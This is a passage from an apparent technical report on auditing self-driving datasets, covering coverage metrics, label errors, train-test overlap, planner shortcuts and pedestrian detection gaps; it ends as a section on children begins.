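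An auditor can count night scenes only if they are labelled. Some labels can be produced without the images. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) used the satellite positioning data in two driving datasets to look up the surrounding roads in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. They obtained road types, widths and height limits for drives that nobody had annotated. They suggest using a weather archive in the same way to find past conditions. Both sources can be wrong about a particular moment, since the map may be out of date and the archive relies on weather models.

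Other attributes are visible only in the pictures, and a fleet records too many pictures for people to label. Ünal and colleagues tested whether general vision-language models could label them without special training. They chose ten images for each of their 232 concepts and measured recall, the share of images for which the model named the right concept. With a plain list of concepts, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.40. When they divided the job among five imagined experts (on signs, weather, markings, scenery and difficult conditions) and gave each a set of reasoning steps, recall rose to 0.73. When they asked the model to check its own answers, recall was 0.36, slightly lower than with the plain list.

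Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well with the same instructions. The researchers judge a recall of 0.73 too low for a car to rely on while driving, but good enough for audits in which people can catch the errors. Newer models may well do better. But most of the images were taken in daytime, each showed its concept unambiguously, and pedestrians were not among the concepts, so the result is little evidence that a model would recognize half-hidden children at night.

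For rare scenes, false labels can distort an audit's count more than missed ones. Suppose 20 of 100,000 scenes show a heavily occluded child at night. A labelling model with a recall of 0.73 finds about 15 of them. If it also wrongly applies the label to one in every 2,000 of the other scenes, it adds 50 false examples. The auditor then counts 65 examples, more than three times the true number. Ünal and colleagues could not measure false labels in their own collection because each image had only one recorded answer. On a public street dataset with broader categories, 18% of GPT-4o's detections were false.

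An auditor can correct for this by checking the 65 scenes by hand, which takes about an hour. Finding the five scenes the model missed is much harder, because they are scattered among nearly 100,000 others.

### Counting combinations

Once the labels are in place, the auditor can measure how much of the ODD the dataset contains. The five attributes in the small description have $4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 432$ full combinations, which is manageable, but each new attribute multiplies the number. Twenty attributes with four values each have more than a trillion combinations.

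Software testers met this problem long before driving data existed, and responded by counting small groups of values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the $t$-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset $D$ as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}$$

where $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid combinations of values from $t$ different attributes and $D^t$ is the set of those that appear in the data. With $t = 2$ the auditor counts pairs, such as "night and child" or "rain and junction". The number of pairs in the example is the sum, over every two attributes, of the product of their numbers of values:

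$$12+16+12+12+12+9+9+12+12+9 = 115$$

Covering every pair of attribute values takes far fewer examples than covering every full combination. Twenty attributes with four values each have only 3,040 such pairs. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) proposed pair coverage for driving data because the number of examples it requires grows only polynomially with the number of attributes.

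Each scene contains ten pairs, so sixteen well-chosen scenes can contain all 115. But those scenes can show at most sixteen of the 27 combinations of light, age and occlusion, so at least eleven must be missing. The heavily occluded child at night from the running example can easily be one of them. The dataset would still cover each pair in that combination, through children at night in plain view, heavily occluded children by day and heavily occluded adults at night.

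Nor does a large dataset solve the problem. Suppose a developer has examples of every full combination except those with a heavily occluded child at night:

| Values counted together ($t$) | Possible combinations | Present in the data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| 2 | 115 | 115 | 100% |
| 3 | 387 | 386 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 648 | 640 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 432 | 416 | 96.3% |

Even when the auditor counts three-way combinations, the coverage score of 99.7% looks excellent. The list of missing combinations is much more useful than the percentage, because someone who knows about road accidents can see that the one missing combination matters.

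The case for testing small groups of values comes from conventional software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) reports that, in studies of real programs, tests of two- to four-way combinations revealed more than 90% of failures. The paper also recommends the technique for object detectors, but warns that a fault may appear only when more values combine than the tests cover. The 90% figure also may not hold for detectors. A program often fails because a programmer mishandled two particular settings, whereas a detector may gradually get worse as darkness, small size and occlusion add up.

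The definition counts only "valid" combinations because impossible ones would lower the score without revealing a real gap. Sahu and Carlan give the example of a metric that counts sunshine with snow and a rainbow as missing, and say that developers should filter such combinations by how likely they are in real life. But the audit no longer checks any combination that developers filter out. For example, a developer who filtered out small children at night, on the assumption that they are never out then, would raise the score while making the car more dangerous.

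The main limit of the measure is that it counts a combination as present even if the dataset has only one image of it. Sahu and Carlan point this out and suggest also checking the number of examples of each scenario. Rabe would make having enough examples a formal property of the dataset, called "sufficient support", alongside completeness and the distribution of examples over scenarios. The distribution matters because 300 frames of one child on one street show less variation than images of 300 different children.

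A related measure compares two datasets with each other. If $D_S$ is the training set and $D_T$ is a set of scenes from the fleet's recent drives, the set difference coverage is

$$SDCC^t = \frac{|D_T^t \setminus D_S^t|}{|D_T^t|}$$

the share of combinations in the recent drives that the training set lacks. If last month's drives contained 110 pairs and 11 of them do not occur in the training set, the value is 0.1. Zero is the best result here. The comparison does not require anyone to decide which combinations are valid, because the fleet has actually met them.

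Some evidence suggests that counting the combinations in a training set is useful. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an analysis of machine-learning failures in which a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model. This supports collecting missing combinations, but including a combination does not guarantee that the network has learned to handle it.

### Estimating what the data has never contained

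An audit of combination coverage can only check for scenes that someone has described in advance. A different calculation estimates how often the car will meet a type of scene that is missing from the data. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea behind it while working on German ciphers in the Second World War.

Suppose the developer records $n$ scenes and sorts them into types, and $f_1$ of the types turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next scene belongs to an unseen type is

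$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 300 types each appear once in 100,000 scenes, the estimated chance that the next scene is of a type not yet in the set is 0.3%. The reasoning is that if one of the 100,000 scenes were removed at random, there would be a 0.3% chance that no remaining scene shared its type, since this is true of only 300 scenes. A new scene has nearly the same chance of being a type the set lacks.

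At a rate of 0.3%, a fleet that passes through a million scenes a day would meet about 3,000 of unseen types, though most would be harmless. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes a version of the estimate that counts only "interesting" items, so it can focus on the scenes that matter. If 12 of the 300 types seen once involve a pedestrian in the car's path, the estimated rate for unseen types of that kind is 0.012%, or 120 scenes a day.

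For 300 types to appear only once, the types must be much finer than the 432 combinations above. The auditor decides how finely to divide them, and this affects the estimate. The data may contain many examples of "child from behind a vehicle", but if the auditor splits that type by distinguishing vans from buses and running from walking, more types will have a single example and the estimate will rise.

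The estimate also assumes that the scenes are independent draws from the traffic the car will meet. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) states this condition and notes that the estimate's bias then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Curated driving data breaks this condition. If the developer counts frames, a child who appeared once in a year of driving may account for 50 of them, so that type of scene no longer counts as seen once. If the developer searches the fleet's recordings for a second example of every rare type, $f_1$ and the estimate both drop to zero, even though the streets hold as many unfamiliar scenes as before, apart from those few types. Removing near-duplicates raises the estimate.

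To estimate how much ordinary traffic the training set fails to cover, the developer can keep a separate random sample of that traffic, with at most one scene from each drive, and never curate it. The auditor then checks what share of the sampled scenes belong to types that the training set lacks. If 40 scenes in 10,000 do, the estimate is 0.4%. This estimate is valid regardless of how the developer assembled the training set, but only for the cities and seasons in which the fleet was driving.

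*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the possibility that the events that trigger failures have a heavy tail, meaning that many kinds of event are each very rare but together common. If so, it may cost too much to discover enough of them to be confident that the car is safe. In the example, a tenfold increase to a million scenes might leave 2,000 types seen once, which would lower the estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

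A developer may also worry about types that the data does contain, but only a few times. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to these with

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}$$

which adds up the probability $P(x)$ of every type that has fewer than $\tau$ examples. They also offer a version that weights each type by how serious a failure would be, which suits a car better, since missing a child is worse than missing a traffic cone. In data from wearable motion sensors and in hospital records, they found that about 95% of real use fell into types with fewer than five examples.

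That figure should not be applied to driving. The hospital sample had only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis codes, and the wearable result came from dividing movements very finely. Pal and colleagues also estimated each type's probability as its share of the data. This assigns zero to types that never appeared, so it omits the probability of unseen types, which Good and Turing set out to estimate. Nobody has shown that five examples are the right threshold for a pedestrian detector, which might need 500 for one type of scene and none for another.

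### Coverage measured inside the network

All of these measures depend on attributes or types that people have defined. An audit can instead use the network's own features, which are the numbers each layer produces when the network processes an image. Images that the network treats alike have similar features. A dataset covers the feature space well if its images are spread over all the regions where real scenes would fall.

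One way to measure this is to record whether each unit in a layer, a neuron, is active or inactive for each image. Two neurons have four possible patterns: both active, neither active, or just one of the two. A layer of $m$ neurons therefore has

$$4\binom{m}{2} = 2m(m-1)$$

pair patterns, or 19,800 for 100 neurons, and the score is the share of them that the dataset produces. This is pair coverage again, with neurons in place of weather and light. Other methods divide the range of each neuron's values into sections and count how many the data reaches, or measure how far a new image lies from the nearest training image. A large distance suggests that the training set held nothing like it, at least as the network represents things.

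Sahu and Carlan applied the neuron patterns to a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.33% of the signs in the original test images. They then altered images until they produced the patterns missing from the test set, and the network missed 98.33% of the signs in the altered images. Looking for missing patterns evidently helped them find inputs that the network could not handle. But an image altered to excite an unusual pair of neurons may not resemble anything a car would see, so the result does not show how often the network would fail on the road.

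A deeper weakness of the measure is that it relies on features from the network under examination. Suppose the training set contains many dustbins beside parked vans but no half-hidden children, and the network produces much the same features for both. The dustbins then fill the region of feature space where the children would be, and the auditor finds no gap. A network is unlikely to learn a distinction that its training data did not require, so the measure is least reliable where the data has the largest gaps. The auditor can reduce the problem by taking features from a different network trained on a much wider range of images, although that network will also miss some distinctions.

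Feature-space coverage is also difficult to use in practice. The features change whenever the developer retrains the network, so scores from before and after retraining are not comparable. A missing pattern, such as "neuron 12 active, neuron 80 inactive", has no plain description that a fleet manager could give a driver sent out to record more data. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* notes that researchers have criticised earlier uses of combinatorial coverage in deep learning. Feature-space coverage is best used as a search tool. If it finds a cluster of unusual images, a person can inspect them and may recognise an attribute that should have been on the list, as fog should have been in the railway case.

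### Filling the gaps and repeating the audit

How easily a developer can fill a gap depends on what is missing. Roads don't move, so Kroth and colleagues could use a map to plan their recordings for an automated truck. They wanted more roundabouts, which are hard for long vehicles, and found only four in nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, and ten in a German truck dataset. There were 33 that a truck could use within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt. They also located 49 tram crossings and some junctions where both roads were only about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of the truck.

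The 33 roundabouts are only planned recording sites, so they are not evidence of coverage until the truck has driven through them. Kroth and colleagues then propose to compare the new recordings with the target ODD, list what is still missing and record again. They concede that they cannot plan for temporary roadworks or other road users' behaviour. A driver can go to a residential street on a rainy night, but cannot safely arrange for a child to step out from behind a van.

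For rare or hazardous scenes, the developer has to search the fleet's existing recordings, stage the event with a dummy on a test track, or create it artificially. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest using simulators and generative models, and propose adding synthetic scenes with hazardous shadows to the test set as objective evidence of safety. These scenes would be objective evidence only if someone had also shown that the network responds to synthetic shadows as it does to real ones. Sahu and Carlan, who used synthetic fog and snow because they lacked the resources to collect real examples, leave to further research whether synthesised test data can replace collected data. A cautious auditor would count real and synthetic examples separately, because a developer could otherwise reach full coverage just by running a simulator.

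Rabe's last step also allows the developer to remove recordings that the described ODD does not need, which reduces the computation needed for training. This is risky because the list of attributes is never complete. Two night scenes with the same light, weather and road type may look interchangeable even though one contains the only child in the dataset with an umbrella.

After filling a gap, the developer needs test results for each combination, alongside the counts, to find out whether the network has learned anything from the new data. If the training set has 500 heavily occluded children at night and the detector still misses 12% of them in testing, more examples of the same kind may not help, and the cause could be the camera, the labels or a shortcut the network has learned. If the test set has only five such children and the detector finds them all, its true miss rate could still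 be almost one in two. Sahu and Carlan recommend checking that new test scenes lower the network's score at first, since scenes it already handles reveal little about its weaknesses.

Abbaspour and colleagues warn that retraining with new data can unpredictably affect properties a developer has already verified, so the developer should rerun the tests for every combination, not only the one that was short of examples.

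Once the cars are on the road, the developer can compare the features of live images with those of the training set, watch for drops in the network's confidence, and have people label a sample of recent drives. If the fleet moves to a new city, the auditor has to start again from the list of attributes.

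## What errors and gaps have audits of driving datasets found?

Most published audits examine public research datasets, because anyone can download and check them. The oldest still in wide use is KITTI, released in 2012 and recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany. Later datasets include nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, Argoverse 2 from six American cities, and collections from Lyft and Waymo. Some of the defects auditors found cause a network to learn the wrong thing, while others are harder to notice because they raise its test score without making it drive better.

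### Missing and misplaced labels

In 2020 Brad Dwyer, founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, checked a dataset that the online school Udacity had released for students of self-driving cars. It holds 15,000 images taken by day around Mountain View, California. VentureBeat reports that about 5,000 of them lacked labels for some objects, including thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists in total. In 217 images nothing was labelled, although they showed cars, trucks, street lights or pedestrians. Other images had labelling boxes that contained no object.

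A network trained on images with unlabelled pedestrians learns to ignore similar people. If pedestrians are unlabelled in the test set, the evaluation counts correct detections of them as false alarms and doesn't count misses.

Nobody knew how much this had harmed networks trained on the Udacity data. Roboflow released a corrected version and planned to train networks on both versions, but had not yet done so when VentureBeat published its article. Udacity replied that it had made the dataset purely for teaching and had never called it complete.

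Professional labelling companies also miss objects. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) searched the validation set of Lyft's Level 5 dataset, which a leading vendor had labelled. They found errors in 32 of its 46 scenes, too many to count box by box. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the recording car.

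Their tool, Fixy, ranks suspected omissions so that human auditors can look at the likeliest ones first. It runs an existing detector on the lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses), links the detector's boxes from frame to frame into tracks, and keeps the tracks that have no human label. It then scores each track by how ordinary the object's size and speed are, compared with objects that people have already labelled:

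$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i$$

Each $p_i$ is the likelihood of one measured size or speed. A truck that appears in two frames, with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 for its size and 0.21 for its speed, scores −1.17. False detections tend to move erratically and change size, so they score lower. On the Lyft scenes, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real omissions, compared with 39% for the best hand-written rule.

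Kang and colleagues also checked every object in one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data. The vendor had missed 24 objects, and Fixy found 18 of them. Elsewhere, Fixy found a motorcycle that both the vendor and an internal audit had missed. It was visible for less than a second between other vehicles. A child stepping out from behind a van may be visible just as briefly. But Fixy can only suggest objects that its detector has found, so an object that both the labeller and the detector miss stays unlabelled. Fixy also discards tracks with two or fewer boxes.

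Kang and colleagues say that their internal detector, trained on audited data, does better than the public one, mainly because the Lyft labels are so poor. But the two detectors' training data also came from different scenes and sensors, and the team did not retrain a network on corrected Lyft labels, so this is weak evidence about the labels alone.

The number of errors found in KITTI depends partly on what the auditor thinks should be labelled. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels are missing or inaccurate. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), researchers relabelled 97 images, which raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955. Nearly all of the 430 new boxes were for cars, most of them largely hidden, far away or cut off by the edge of the image. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also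 found that most errors concern small objects. However, *AutoVDC* (2025), which describes an automated check by vision-language models, counts KITTI's boxes around almost completely hidden objects as errors, because the camera image doesn't show those objects.

Unless the developer has set a limit on occlusion, one of these audits could therefore add a box for a half-hidden child while another flags the same box as a mistake.

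The semi-automatic correction method in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* left up to 66% of label errors undetected. The paper also found that poor-quality relabelling may introduce more errors than it fixes. It announces the release of checked pedestrian labels for KITTI.

Simulated data can contain such errors too, even though the simulator knows where everything is. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found serious flaws in Bench2Drive, a dataset and test from the CARLA driving simulator. Parked vehicles had no labels in all but two of the simulated towns, and many boxes for pedestrians and traffic signs were in the wrong place. A network trained on these labels learns to classify cars waiting in traffic as vehicles but not parked cars, and its planner can use this difference as a shortcut. The researchers recorded new data because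 they could not repair the dataset, whose makers had not published the routes or the code of the program that drove the car.

### Test scenes from streets the network already knows

A dataset with perfect labels can still give a misleading test score. In nuScenes and Argoverse 2, no drive is split between the training and test sets, but the cars drove along the same streets many times, so the two sets share locations. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) found that about 85% of the test samples in nuScenes and 42% of those in Argoverse 2 were within five metres of a training sample.

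This matters a lot for online mapping, the task of drawing the lanes and road edges around the car from its current sensor data. A network can recognise a building on the corner and reproduce the road layout it learned there. Detecting other cars is little affected, because they will have moved between drives.

To measure how much networks relied on this, Lilja and colleagues re-split the data so that the sets covered separate areas of the same cities. They retrained several networks and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a network misses lines or draws ones that don't exist. On nuScenes, the best camera-based network, MapTRv2, dropped from 72.7 to 26.2. On Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area, it dropped from 65.3 to 55.2.

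Two other results support the explanation that the networks memorized streets. One network trained on the original division drew a road edge that the cameras could not see. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original division but at most 0.7 on the separated one, so the extra frames helped almost only on streets in the training data.

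Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same overlap in NAVSIM, a later benchmark for end-to-end models. In NAVSIM a planner receives the sensor data from one recorded moment and proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds. The scoring program moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times W$$

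where $NC$ penalises collisions that are the car's fault, $DAC$ is zero if the car leaves the road, and $W$ is a weighted average for progress, comfort and keeping clear of other objects. Published scores multiply this by 100.

Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They made a second split with 0.2% overlap, trained planners on each version, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had used for training. This is fairer than scoring each planner on its own test set, as Lilja and colleagues did, because one test set may be harder. The three planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had not trained on the same streets. A planner that cannot recognise places, because it has no cameras or lidar, scored 1.5 points lower.

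The loss of 3.4 points doesn't show the larger change in the worst outcomes. For DrivoR, the best of these planners, the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 2.7% to 5.5%. The losses occurred mainly where a training drive had passed the same spot. The planner DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at such places and 0.7 elsewhere.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had reached the opposite conclusion, that planners were unlikely to be memorising places. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found that DrivoR did no worse there. Their test included artificial views from positions the recording car had never occupied. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary recorded scenes and two other planners, both of which lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh.

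Both results could be right, since the tests and planners differ. For recorded scenes, Poh and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they held the scenes fixed and showed that most of the gap disappears at places no training drive had visited. They did not test whether the gap persists with artificial views, and they trained DrivoR only once on each data split.

A robotaxi that works in one city may drive better if its model has memorized the streets there, and its maker could reasonably test it on streets in its training data. The test score becomes misleading when someone uses it to support a claim about driving in a new city.

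### Planners that hardly need to look

Driving datasets consist largely of uneventful driving. The car goes straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and a planner can often predict the next three seconds by assuming the car keeps the same speed. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received the car's recent path and motion but no camera or lidar data. It performed similarly to planners that used sensors, and its average error was about 20% lower.

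Since the recent path came from a human driver, it may have given away part of the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023). Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two well-known end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, which also receive the car's own motion. The standard error is the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions:

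$$e_t = \sqrt{(\hat{x}_t - x_t)^2 + (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}$$

These are their results, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead:

| Planner | Error (m) | Collisions with objects | Crossings of the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with its speed input set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98% | 1.23% |
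| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |

On error and collisions, Ego-MLP did about as well as the models with cameras. VAD kept planning plausible paths when it could see nothing, but a wrong speed ruined its plans. (The low figure for road edges in that row arises because a planner that believes it is standing still hardly moves.)

With blank images, VAD's collision rate rose by about 60% and its crossings of the road edge by half. Li and colleagues describe the effect of blank images as minor, which is true of the average error. The cameras evidently helped in a small number of scenes, too few to change that average much.

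*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends tests on recorded data, noting that they are quick to run. It attributes the result to the many simple scenes in nuScenes and the choice of measures. Designers have also tried to make planners depend less on the vehicle's speed. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents a model whose error grows much less than VAD's when the speed input is wrong.

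To counter this shortcut, NAVSIM filters out scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed. A simple network given only the car's own motion and command now scores 66.4, far below DrivoR's 93.7. But Löwens and colleagues found another shortcut. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored data from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. The data show the layout of the street and how busy it tends to be, but not which road users are there now. The altered planner still scored 91.1.

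It did this partly by driving more cautiously where traffic was usually dense. It was also given the car's initial speed and acceleration, so if the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, it could continue braking. That was usually enough because the horizon was only four seconds.

This planner could not have detected a child stepping out from behind a van, yet its NAVSIM score was within three points of that of a planner that could. A high NAVSIM score is therefore poor evidence that a planner responds to current traffic, though the result does not show that ordinary planners ignore their cameras. The same change lowered scores much more on Bench2Drive, where the simulator updates what the planner sees after each step.

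### Learning to brake because the car is braking

Imbalance explains why a shortcut reduces training error, but imitation learning has another problem that would remain in a balanced dataset. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with an imaginary car that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off because nobody has pressed the brake, and the car doesn't slow for pedestrians.

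The network has mistaken the dashboard light, an effect of braking, for its cause. Training teaches it how likely each action $A$ is when it observes the situation $X$, written $p(A \mid X)$. To drive by itself, it needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, which is how likely the driver would be to take each action if someone set the situation from outside. If an experimenter switched the light on by hand, the driver wouldn't brake, which would show that the light doesn't cause braking, but recordings contain no such experiments.

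The car's own speed and acceleration can mislead a network just as the light can. Suppose a recorded driver sees the child and brakes. The first frame shows the child and a steady speed, but dozens of later frames show the child and a falling speed. A network can fit nearly all of those frames by learning to keep braking once the speed is falling. A coverage audit would still count every frame as an example of braking for a child. A test on recordings would not reveal the mistake either, since the recorded driver always starts the braking.

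More information can therefore make a network drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game that compared two networks, only one of which received the car's past positions. That network predicted held-out human driving better. When the networks drove on their own, however, it averaged 145 units of distance and 6.5 collisions, while the other averaged 269 units and 3.4 collisions. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is the firmer result.

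As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that leads to good behaviour by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do. This worked in simple control tasks and video games. Letting the network act on a real road would mean trying out networks that brake for the wrong reason, so a developer would have to run the trials in simulation or rely on the expert.

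*PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that planners trained in CARLA still learn shortcuts, and traces these to demonstrations by a program that reacts too predictably to each situation. It also finds that the obstacles in the standard scenarios vary too little for planners to learn to understand a scene. Recording more demonstrations from the same program would not fix either problem.

### Distant objects and foreign cars

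A car travelling at 130 km/h needs a long view. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023), in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, calculate the distance it covers while braking at 7 metres per second squared:

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{36^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 92.6 \text{ m}$$

They then counted the labelled objects beyond that distance in six datasets:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0 | 0 |
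| Waymo | 0 | 0 |
| ONCE | 0 | 0 |
| A2D2 | 0 | 4 |
| nuScenes | 6 | 2,464 |
| Lyft Level 5 | 55 | 1,574 |

The limit is lenient because it allows no time to react, and a half-second delay would add another 18 metres. Diviš and colleagues suggest that the causes include insufficient camera resolution and rules against labelling very small objects. Waymo's public dataset restricts its lidar to 75 metres, so labels that depend on lidar cannot extend far enough.

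Diviš and colleagues did not train a detector, so they did not measure how many distant objects one would miss. The gap matters less in cities, where most of these datasets were recorded, because by the same formula a car needs only about 14 metres to brake from 50 km/h and about 5 metres from 30 km/h. But for motorway driving, the datasets contain almost no data for training or testing a detector at the distances where a car would need to start braking.

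Moving to another country can make a lidar detector much less accurate, even at close range. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained lidar detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the others. On fully visible cars within 30 metres in Waymo's validation scenes, a detector trained on Waymo's American data scored 85.3 out of 100, while the same design trained on KITTI's German data scored 11.9.

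The main cause was a difference in car size. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, while in Germany it was a hatchback about four metres long. The score counts a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than 70%, measured as their shared volume divided by the total volume they cover. A box that sits inside the true one but is 20% too short, 10% too narrow and 10% too low has an overlap of $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 65\%$ and counts as a miss. When Wang and colleagues corrected for the average size of local cars, the score rose by as much as 41.4 points.

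The German detector therefore detected most American cars but often drew their boxes too small. This is dangerous when a planner has to judge a gap, though less dangerous than missing a car. The sensors also differed between the datasets, so country does not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues concentrated on cars, and a correction for average size may not help with pedestrians, who vary in clothing, age and behaviour as well as height.

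### Repairs, and data that outsiders cannot see

Fixes published for one dataset are not always applied to the next. Lilja and colleagues released separated splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 in 2023, but NAVSIM, which appeared later, had an even larger overlap. Poh and colleagues have since released a separated split for NAVSIM. Developers can still report scores on the original splits, so readers have to check which split was used.

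Scoring programs can also contain errors. *Driving on Registers* (2026), which introduced DrivoR, reports that the scoring program in the second version of NAVSIM failed to filter out planner errors that the human driver also made in the same scene. After the repair, DrivoR ranked first among the planners compared.

Other defects are harder to repair once the data has been collected. Nobody can add labels for objects that the sensors did not record, and discarding straight driving from nuScenes would leave a much smaller dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues also found that many publications call their data "high quality" or "diverse" without giving detailed statistics on label quality, coverage targets or controls against leakage. Outsiders can fill in the missing information when the data is public, as they did for KITTI and Lyft.

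Outsiders can't check the private recordings that companies use to train the cars they put on the road, so they don't know how many pedestrians the labellers missed, whether the test streets also appear in the training set, or how much of the data shows anything other than steady driving. Dwyer told a reporter that he hoped companies with cars on the road were much more rigorous than Udacity. They may be, since their own auditors check labels and they can record the same street as often as they like. But in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), practitioners describe some of the same defects, including too many sunny scenes and labelling errors that recur because nobody reports them back to the labellers.

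None of these audits traced a defect in a dataset to a crash on a public road. To establish such a link, an investigator would need the version of the training data used for the software that was driving, which an outsider can get only from the developer, and would have to find the gap or wrong labels in it. The developer would then have to repair the data, retrain the network and show that it no longer fails in the same scene.

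## Are some pedestrians detected less reliably, and is the training data the cause?

A gap in the training data could make a car more dangerous for some pedestrians than for others. Since 2019, several research teams have labelled the people in image datasets by age, gender or skin tone, run detectors on the images and compared how often the detectors miss people in each group. The detectors miss children much more often than adults. The evidence for differences by gender and skin tone is weaker, and these studies do not establish how much of the difference between children and adults comes from the training data.

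### Counting misses by group

The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of a group $g$ that the detector fails to find:

$$MR_g = \frac{FN_g}{TP_g + FN_g}$$

$TP_g$ is the number of people in the group whom the detector found, and $FN_g$ is the number it missed. A person normally counts as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Researchers then subtract one group's miss rate from the other's.

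The share of pedestrians a detector misses depends on its confidence threshold. Detectors give every box a confidence score, and developers discard boxes that score below a threshold they choose. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that CSP, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 13% of pedestrians with no threshold and 52% with a threshold of 0.75. A fair comparison therefore uses the same threshold for the groups being compared. Lowering it for everyone would find more children, but the car would also brake more often for things that aren't there. These comparisons leave out false alarms, because a box with no pedestrian in it can't be assigned to an age or gender group.

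### Skin tone and loosely drawn boxes

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) compared lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K, a dataset recorded in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how readily it burns, and grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. In a trial, even a single annotator labelled the same small image differently on different occasions, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. Three crowd workers labelled each person in the training set. The researchers labelled the validation set themselves, which gave them 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people to test on.

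They tested eight public detectors trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs, and measured average precision, which falls with both misses and false detections. When a box had to overlap the labelled one by 75% to count as correct, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors evidently found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

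An inaccurate box can still be dangerous. A box of the right width but three-quarters of the right height has a 75% overlap with the correct box. If a car estimated distance only from the height of the box, it would put a child who is 7.5 metres away at a distance of 10 metres. A car with lidar would measure the distance directly.

The gap may also be partly due to chance. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a detector's score could be off by 17 points for the darker-skinned group and 8 points for the lighter-skinned group, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. All eight detectors did worse on the darker-skinned group under the stricter overlap requirement, but they were all tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement does not make the sample larger. The gap also appeared on the larger training set, which is better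 evidence that it is not just chance.

### Children

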